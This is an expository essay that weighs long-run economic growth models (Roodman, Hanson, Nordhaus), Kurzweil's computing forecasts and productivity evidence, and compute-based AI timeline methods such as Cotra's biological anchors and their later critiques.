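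Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date, simulating what came next, and comparing actual output with the simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied. Output since 1960 has been low in the simulated range, which means recent growth has been slower than the model predicted.

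The forecast is as early as 2047 partly because the fitted curve doesn't reflect that slowdown. With b at 0.55, a curve that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 must grow at about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Using that rate in the formula with the same b moves the date to about 2069. Adding data has also made the forecast later. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031, 16 years earlier than with the data through 2019.

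### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, who researches the long-run effects of AI, doubts that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginnings of agriculture until the twentieth century. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older pattern. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

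His main complaint is about the data. He reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's output series inherits much of this weakness. For the period before 1500, Roodman fills the gaps between a few estimates of income per person by assuming that income rose with population.

With so few early population figures, one error can create or remove an acceleration. Kremer's table puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average annual growth rose from about 0.04% before AD 1 to 0.06% after it. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead fell from about 0.04% to 0.03%.

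| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | about 1,850 years | about 1,130 years |
| 255 million | about 1,670 years | about 2,030 years |

If the larger figure is right, growth slowed after AD 1. An error of that size is quite possible, since a database that Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for AD 1.

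Roodman checked whether errors in the ancient data affect his date. Multiplying the earliest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the median only from 2047 to 2043. Dividing them by the same amounts moved it to 2050. The date therefore changes little if the early figures are all too high or all too low. The check doesn't address the problem in the table, where one figure is wrong relative to its neighbours.

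Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the growth rate doesn't have to rise in strict proportion to output (b = 1) for output to reach infinity in a finite time, since any b above 0 is enough. This is mathematically correct, but the early data don't show that b was above 0. Garfinkel's estimate of b from population figures up to 1700 ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were also compatible with plain exponential growth (b = 0). Roodman also argued that verbal comparisons of how well two curves fit mean little unless each side specifies how random errors behave, because almost any curve fits if the errors can take any form.

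Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but he thinks this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up between 1500 and the twentieth century, when the data are better, and it did so over several centuries instead of in one jump. Three separate exponentials also have more parameters than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong.

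Garfinkel answers that a messy transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed the Old World's population to surge after 1500, and this surge may have been a fluke. Industrial economies also differ from farming ones in many ways, including fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Roodman has since said that growth may well come in episodes, which may all be in the past. His own results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are some evidence for this. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data.

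The strongest evidence for acceleration therefore comes from a single period, from about 1500 to 1960, which can't show whether growth tends to accelerate or did so only once.

Some economists doubt that even modern productivity grows exponentially. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Total output can still accelerate if labour and capital grow fast enough, so this doesn't refute Roodman. But a forecaster could look at the modern record and expect the percentage growth of productivity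 to keep falling unless the yearly gain steps up again.

### Reading a date from either curve

Hanson's modes are a better guide to how fast the next transformation might be than to when it will start. To date the next mode, he supposes that each mode adds a similar amount of growth before giving way. That rule implies that the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If he instead counts the growth of a mode's own term while that term is the largest, the dates are 2067 and 2075. Both rules rely on two completed modes, and the data don't favour either rule.

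His hindcast had the same weakness. Given only data up to 1900, the three-mode model gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, very close to the 6.3 from the full series. But it predicted that industry would become the largest mode in 2060 instead of 2020, and that the economy would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when growth in the data was 37-fold.

Hanson's other forecasts from the period also vary widely. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued from the supply of investment that a switch to fast growth was about a century and a half away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he extrapolated from past growth modes and suggested a switch within about 50 years, to a doubling time of between one month and four years.

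Recent growth counts against his fitted curve as well as Roodman's. The three-mode formula averages the growth rates of farming and industry at the point where industry overtakes farming, which implies growth of about 5.7% a year in 2020. The actual rate of about 3.7% isn't quite comparable, because DeLong's series includes an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to account for better quality and variety of goods. Spreading that rise evenly over the period adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the actual rate, which is still more than a point below the formula's.

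The hyperbolic curve uses every data point instead of just the transitions. The date it gives assumes that b stays the same and that growth returns to the old trend, which it has been falling behind for about sixty years. If the industrial revolution was a one-off, the curve has no bearing on the future. A forecaster can reasonably use the long record to reject the idea that growth must stay near 3% forever, because growth has changed enormously before, but the record is too thin to support a choice between 2047 and 2150.

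World output would also give little warning of a new growth mode. In Hanson's illustration of a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the annual growth rate in 2041 is only 6% higher than before, as if 4% growth had become 4.24%. A change that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary economic fluctuations. Yet by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

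Neither curve shows which technology drove the growth, because both are fitted to total output. Hanson's fit produces doubling times and dates, and he added the names "farming" and "industry" afterwards. Roodman's equation has no separate term for any invention. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion, but he bases this on what machines can already do, not on the output series. Forecasters who want to know which developments to watch, or when a particular machine will arrive, still have to extrapolate a narrower domain.

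Hanson's model suggests that forecasters could look for a new growth mode while it is still small, since it should be growing at close to its eventual rate well before it affects total output. He notes that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. For the next mode he mentions computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. But he also observes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when the size of the surrounding economy limits them, and forecasters can't tell from world output which one will be the exception.

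## Does progress in computing foreshadow change in the rest of the economy?

Hanson mentioned computer hardware as a possible early sign of a new growth mode. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil goes much further, treating computing as the best-measured case of a law that covers all technology. If he is right, anyone who can extend the computing curve can also foresee upheaval in medicine, materials, daily life and the economy.

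### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, models a feedback loop in which engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. In his model, V is the computing power a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so W grows exponentially. He then adds N, total spending on computing, which also grows exponentially, and makes the growth of W proportional to N × V. The percentage growth rate of V is then proportional to N, so it rises exponentially. V's doubling time keeps shrinking, but V never reaches infinity at a finite date, as it would under hyperbolic growth.

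Kurzweil's evidence is the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The series is an envelope curve over five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected transistors to reach the limit of how small they could get by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, because a successor had arrived each time before. Forecasters who extended the curve of travel speed in the 1960s also assumed that a successor would arrive.

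Kurzweil then charts similar growth in computer memory, internet hosts and communication speeds, and points to DNA sequencing as another example. All of these concern the handling of information, but he also predicts results that depend on much else, including robots the size of blood cells that scan the brain from inside by 2030. He wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year.

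DNA sequencing did get cheaper even faster than transistors, as Farmer and Lafond's figures show. But US life expectancy rose by less than two years in the decade after the essay. Cheap sequencing gave biologists far more data, but they still had to work out what it meant, develop treatments and run trials that take years. Kurzweil (2006) made a narrower claim that holds up better. He said he could probably give the right figure for the cost of computing in 2010 or of sequencing a DNA base pair in 2012, but some other things were hard to predict.

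### Why the scorecards disagree

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked two groups of volunteers, one of nine people and one from a volunteering website, to rate 172 of the 2009 predictions as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. He later repeated the exercise with 34 people and 105 predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the percentages. A stricter grader reviewed a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, most of them for 2009 or 2019, and passed only 4 of the 59 that seemed clear enough to rate.

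| Grader | Predictions | Share right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | correct, or off by a year or two |
| Armstrong's first group | 172 for 2009 | 42% of ratings | true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 for 2009 | 30% of ratings | true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 2019 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% of ratings | true or weakly true |
| Strict grader | 59 | 7% | every part true as written |

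Much of the gap comes from predictions with several parts. Armstrong split Kurzweil's text into separate statements and gave credit for those that were "weakly true", while the strict grader failed a prediction if any part was wrong. For example, the strict grader failed Kurzweil's prediction that people in 2009 would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had caught on. If a prediction has three parts, each with an independent 60% chance of coming true, scoring the parts separately gives 60% on average, but all three will come true only 22% of the time.

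None of these scores reflects how bold a prediction was, and some predictions that scored well didn't depend on Kurzweil's law. One of the few predictions the strict grader passed was that the economy would keep growing. Of the predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers gave the best average rating to the one that an underclass would still exist.

### Hardware and its uses

The graders didn't publish separate scores for hardware and its uses, but the individual predictions suggest a pattern. Kurzweil's forecast of the price of computing did well at first. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and a good graphics card of that year could do so, if simple arithmetic operations count as calculations.

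Kurzweil expected that in 2019 about $4,000 in 1999 dollars, or roughly $6,000 in 2019 dollars, would buy 20 million billion calculations a second. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an expensive iMac Pro, which could do about 11 trillion, and finds a shortfall of about a thousandfold. Graphics chips came closer, particularly on low-precision arithmetic. At one doubling a year, a thousandfold shortfall is a delay of ten years.

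His predictions about use were further off. He expected that by 2009 people would dictate most text and driverless cars would be in use on highways. By 2019, he expected computers to do most of the driving, simulated teachers to do most of the teaching, and paper documents to be almost obsolete. But a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thinks the software predictions held up better than those about the form of the hardware, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, so the contrast isn't simply between hardware and software. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use in the late 2010s, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. These capabilities arrived late, and the changes in how people live have been slower still. Albright's judges likewise gave their best marks to forecasts about computers and communication themselves.

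### Computing soared while productivity didn't

Kurzweil also applied the law to the economy. He noted that annual growth in US labour productivity (output per hour worked) had risen from 1.6% until 1994 to 2.4% after that, and had reached 5.3% in mid-2000. He concluded that productivity growth was entering an explosive phase and denied that the boom of the 1990s had been a bubble. He also held that the pace of technical progress doubles every decade. If productivity growth had done the same, it would have risen from 2.4% to almost 10% by 2020. Instead, it averaged less than 1.5% in the 2010s.

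Over a longer period, too, computing has improved much faster than US output per hour. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. That would have cut the cost by a factor of about 10^24, but his chart spans only 16 powers of ten. The figure fits the chart if it means that the computing a dollar buys grew by 53% a year, or nearly 50 trillion-fold over the period. US output per hour grew by a little over 2% a year, or about fivefold.

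The economy also hasn't sped up and slowed down in step with computing. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, when few firms had a computer. It then grew by only about 1.5% a year until 1995, while businesses bought computers by the million. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists call this mismatch Solow's paradox.

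The paradox arises partly because computers were a small part of business capital in the 1980s, so even very fast improvement could not add much to growth. Economists estimate an input's contribution to growth by multiplying its growth rate by its share of income. If computers earn 1% of national income and the stock of computing power grows by 20% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to growth.

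By the late 1990s the share was larger. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, divided the growth of US output per hour, in percentage points a year, roughly as follows:

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per worker | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Greater efficiency in making that technology | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
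| Everything else | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Total growth of output per hour | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

On these figures, computing accounted for about half of growth during the revival and about half of the speed-up. Nearly half of computing's contribution came from the industry that made the machines. The revival ended after nine years, although computers kept getting cheaper.

### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David thought computers were following the path of the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that central power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

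The delay came from the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the engine, and had to run the whole system even when they needed only a few machines. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

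The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and shut down one section without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings and people who knew how to lay them out, and few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the jump to electrification.

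Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most of the economy uses them and they prompt further invention in the fields that adopt them. David's comparison of the two deserves some credit as a forecast, because productivity growth revived in 1995, five years after he published it. But the comparison isn't a reliable guide to how long computing takes to raise productivity, because the answer depends on the starting date. Electricity took about 40 years to go from the first power stations to the boom of the 1920s. Counting 40 years from the first commercial computers in 1951 gives 1991, close to the revival, while counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 gives 2011, in the middle of a slump.

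*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers an accounting version of the argument. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and the firm moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around new software. Production falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10% because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Once the 10 return to production, the firm might make 110 units. Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J. The paper estimates that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level.

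This is a good reason to expect some delay, but it makes a forecast hard to test because the theory allows for both a dip in productivity and a later climb. Unless a forecaster says in advance when the climb will begin, or measures the hidden investment directly, almost no productivity figure could count against the theory.

### Weak links

David's argument implies that the gains from cheap computing will arrive eventually, but most of them may never arrive if other tasks hold output back. Suppose a product takes an hour of calculation and an hour of assembly, and neither task can replace the other. If computers make the calculation a thousand times faster, it takes 3.6 seconds, but assembly still takes an hour. A worker's output nearly doubles, from one unit every two hours to almost one an hour. Assembly is then the weak link, so another thousandfold improvement in calculation would raise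 output by only 0.1%, while halving the assembly time would nearly double it.

How much this matters for the whole economy depends on how easily people can replace other things with information. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If information becomes 1% cheaper compared with other inputs, producers use about σ% more of it compared with them. A standard formula for output Y is

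Y = (½X^r + ½Z^r)^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ,

where X is the input of information and Z is everything else. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of X times Z.) Suppose X, Z and Y all start at 1, and only X grows.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output when X is 1,000 | Output when X is 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1.25 | 96 | about 42,000 |

Nordhaus calls substitution the central question. If σ is above 1, the economy shifts towards its fastest-improving input and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, further improvement in computing eventually stops mattering. Consumers can also shift their spending towards fast-improving goods, but this can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest sector, so growth without limit requires easy substitution in production.

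The evidence on consumers suggests an elasticity below 1. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012, and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending. When phone calls and computers get cheaper, people buy more of them, but spending on them still shrinks relative to spending on housing or health care.

Nordhaus also criticises Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, who wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do but would not greatly accelerate productivity. Nordhaus thinks that if the first claim were true, the second would probably be false. If a machine could do every task, productivity would no longer be limited by tasks that only people can do.

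### Tests for an economic singularity

Economists use "singularity" here for a sharp rise in growth driven by information technology. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains, the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper proposed six signs that one is approaching. They include:

- an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1
- faster productivity growth
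- a rising share of income for the owners of capital
- a stock of capital that grows faster than output
- a rising share of information technology within that capital

These tests are useful because the economy can fail them. Nordhaus's simulation holds labour constant, makes capital 10% more effective each year and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, and capital's share of income slowly rises. A forecaster can therefore look for signs of acceleration before growth becomes extraordinary.

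Hanson reports in *Failed Singularity Model* that four of the six signs pointed away from a singularity; productivity growth, for example, was slowing. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks such indicators, with rules for judging how strong the evidence from each one is. It cautions that positive readings would be consistent with an AI-driven takeoff but would not prove that one was coming.

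Recent data bear most directly on productivity growth, but early estimates for 2025 disagree. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports the view of Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms entered the curve's "harvest phase". The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, gives an estimate of about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of about 2%. Productivity growth would fail Nordhaus's test on the lower estimate and pass it on the higher one, but only for a single year, which is far too short to establish acceleration.

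### What AI has added so far

Programming should be among the first kinds of work to respond to AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Weak links could produce a gap of that size. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and approval take as long as before. Releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. The true division of time may be different, and some of the extra code may be less useful, but a forecaster who extrapolated from coding activity would have badly overestimated the number of finished products.

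The effect of AI is harder to isolate in the wider economy. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics sees a large contribution from AI, because output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. He attributes earlier job cuts to overhiring during the pandemic, but notes that the cuts continued after those industries began to boom.

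But output can outgrow employment for many other reasons. According to The Economist's article, it has done so by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. The article also cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributes about 90% of US growth between January and June 2025 to spending on data centres and similar investment. That spending raises output while companies build and equip the centres, whether or not the AI later makes its users more productive.

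*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the present with earlier productivity surges. From 1995 to 2000, US output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the 2009 financial crisis, productivity rose mainly because employers cut labour faster than output fell. CSIS thinks recent growth looks more like the 2009 episode. If so, the harvest Brynjolfsson describes has not yet appeared in the form it took in the 1990s, when firms produced much more.

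### A long lag or a poor indicator?

A leading indicator has to match its target's changes of pace, and computing doesn't match the economy's at any lag, even though the electric motor and the revival of 1995 both support the idea that it leads by several decades. Productivity growth halved after 2004. If computing led by 20 or 40 years, its progress should have slowed sharply in the 1980s or the 1960s, but Kurzweil's data show it speeding up throughout.

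The closest match between progress in computing and growth in the wider economy has almost no lag. Dale Jorgenson argued in 2001 that chip prices had begun to fall faster around 1995, just as productivity growth picked up. This is evidence that computing affects growth, but it would have given a forecaster very little warning.

Computing has been a poor leading indicator for the economy as a whole, despite being an important cause of growth. The price curve for computing doesn't show how much firms spend on computers, how far they have redesigned their work, or which tasks computers still can't do. A forecaster in 1987 or 2004 needed to know all three to predict productivity.

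Productivity has grown modestly for seventy years, while machines could do only some of the work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. Weak links would no longer hold output back in the same way, and the past record would be a bad guide to what followed. But we can't tell from the falling price of computation when machines will be able to do all of the work.

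## Can computing power date the arrival of human-level AI?

Some forecasters have used the human brain as a threshold to turn the falling price of computation into a date for human-level AI. They estimate how much computing a brain does, or how much it would take to produce something as capable, and extend the hardware trend until it reaches that level.

### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

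1. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

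Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010. Ten years after making that projection, Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

The hardware arrived when Moravec predicted. A gaming graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion simple calculations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions a second that he estimated would match the human brain. But the hardware alone didn't produce human-level AI, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program.

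Moravec argued that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware. In a 1998 exchange on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hanson asked him whose hardware he meant. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, Hanson argued, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The question matters because developers now produce the leading AI systems by running thousands of chips together for months, so the price of one cheap machine is a poor guide to what they can build.

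### The cost of training

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, rather than run one. She measured computation in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic, and first estimated how much would be needed with 2020 algorithms. She considered six "anchors" and assigned each a probability of being the right guide.

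| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model that learns from tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Model with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model that learns from tasks of hours or days | 30% |
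| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model that learns from tasks of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second and multiplied this by 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, to get 10^24 FLOP. She raised the median to 10^27 because machines need far more examples than people do. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP a second to get 10^41 FLOP. Most of the 10^25 comes from nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that their nervous systems together may do more computing than all human brains.

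For the neural-network anchors, she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α.

F is the computation the model performs in a second of work at human speed, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. KP^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs, with α at about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether the model did well on one example. Doubling the model's size doubles F and multiplies the number of examples by 2^0.8, so total computation rises about 3.5-fold. H matters more, because lengthening it from a minute to a year multiplies the requirement by more than 500,000. With F at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, the median requirement ranged from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

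Cotra also used the absence of transformative AI as evidence. AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train. She reasoned that if that much computation, or somewhat more, were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have paid for one. She therefore ruled out training requirements below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10^27 FLOP.

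### From a requirement to a date

To get a date, Cotra had to forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing required, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much anyone would spend on a single training run. She assumed the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years.

Cotra's evidence on algorithms came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers could directly optimize their image-recognition scores but couldn't test improvements on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She settled on a halving time of two to three years, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic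 progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. She said her several changes to the model came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. So the same framework could yield a date 12 years earlier without much new data.

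In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, proposed a different way to set the threshold. Its Direct Approach uses scaling laws, which predict how a language model's errors fall as training computation grows. Part of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest, d, measures how far the model's text differs from a person's. An ideal judge gathers d units of evidence from each token (a word or part of a word), so it needs about (ln 10)/d tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1 that a machine wrote the text. That is about 230 tokens if d is 0.01 and 2,300 if d is 0.001. A model whose work the judge couldn't distinguish from a scientist's over the length of a research paper could presumably do much of what the scientist does. The scaling law gives the computation needed to make d small enough for the model to reach that standard.

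With this approach, the forecaster chooses how long the text must be instead of making a comparison with brains. It probably overestimates the computing power required, since a model can be useful long before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's. The forecaster still has to predict prices, spending and algorithms, which people disagree about. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with the forecasts of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Their figures differed substantially from hers, and putting them into her model changed its output.

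### Does the brain set a threshold?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that none of these calculations could date human-level AI, because brains and computers use computation so differently. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect it when computers matched the brain's number of operations.

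He also expected researchers to find methods that need less computing power. If the methods of 2020 would succeed only in the 2050s, people would have three decades to find better ones, so 2052 should be nearer the end of the plausible range than the middle.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly didn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had found in the method, but defended it as a way to put limits on the date. A fast-growing metric can limit the date even if the threshold is very uncertain. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 14 powers of ten apart. Effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would cross that gap in 13 years if it grew 12-fold a year, or in 35 years if it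 grew 2.5-fold a year.

The reply supports the late end of the range better than the early end. A method that reproduced everything evolution did ought to be sufficient, and Cotra gave reasons to expect engineers to do better, for example by using far fewer organisms than nature did. But nothing about brains rules out a method that needs far less computation. Treated as an upper limit, her estimate is also closer to Yudkowsky's view than it seems from their argument, since he too thought the date would probably come earlier.

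A more specific problem came to light only in 2026, when Alexander shared a comment from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged the efficiency of machines relative to the brain using reference points that included dialysis machines compared with kidneys and solar panels compared with leaves. Most of these comparisons don't depend on the AI algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet Cotra counted algorithmic progress from 2020.

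The starting year can therefore change the answer greatly. Suppose someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and got the same requirement for that year's algorithms. If algorithms then became three times as efficient every year, the requirement in 2020 would have been about 3.5 billion times lower than Cotra's. Even with effective compute growing 12-fold a year, that would bring the date forward by about nine years.

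The evolution anchor also divides critics. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) treats the nematodes as a sign that the whole procedure had lost touch with reality. Multiplying rough guesses works only if each one is roughly right, and fails if any of them has no connection to the thing being estimated. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, for example, usually give an answer within about a factor of five. Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the middle one barely changes the date. This makes the result less sensitive to the nematodes, but it isn't evidence that the middle anchor is right.

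### Assumed and actual growth

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened after 2020. He thinks she was right to expect that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and that effective compute would remain a useful measure. Her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were also close. But algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, rather than the 1.3 times she assumed. She also left out the length of training runs, which developers extended to get more computation from the same chips.

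Much of Alexander's evidence comes from John Crox's 2025 revision of a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model was a successor to Cotra's and added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Using Epoch's data, Crox reports in *Takeoff speeds update* that the physical computation used in training had grown about 4- to 5-fold a year. With better algorithms included, effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year, while Davidson's original model assumed about 2.5-fold. Alexander gives the actual rate as 10.7-fold and the assumed rate as 3.6-fold.

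The difference between those assumed rates matters. Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI from the systems of 2020 at roughly a trillion-fold increase in effective compute. With constant growth, that gives the following dates:

| Growth in effective compute | Time for a trillion-fold rise | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (assumed, according to Crox) | 30 years | 2050 |
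| 3.6-fold a year (assumed, according to Alexander) | 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year (actual, according to Alexander) | 12 years | 2032 |
| 12-fold a year (actual, according to Crox) | 11 years | 2031 |

Alexander blames the late date mainly on algorithmic progress, which by his figures accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. By Crox's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for only about half, and faster growth in physical computation accounts for the rest.

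*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra had put most of her effort into the threshold and comparatively little into prices, algorithms and spending. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that she used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. Her distribution for the date was therefore too narrow, even though her range for the threshold spanned more than 20 powers of ten. The distribution gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median that Alexander considered current in 2026.

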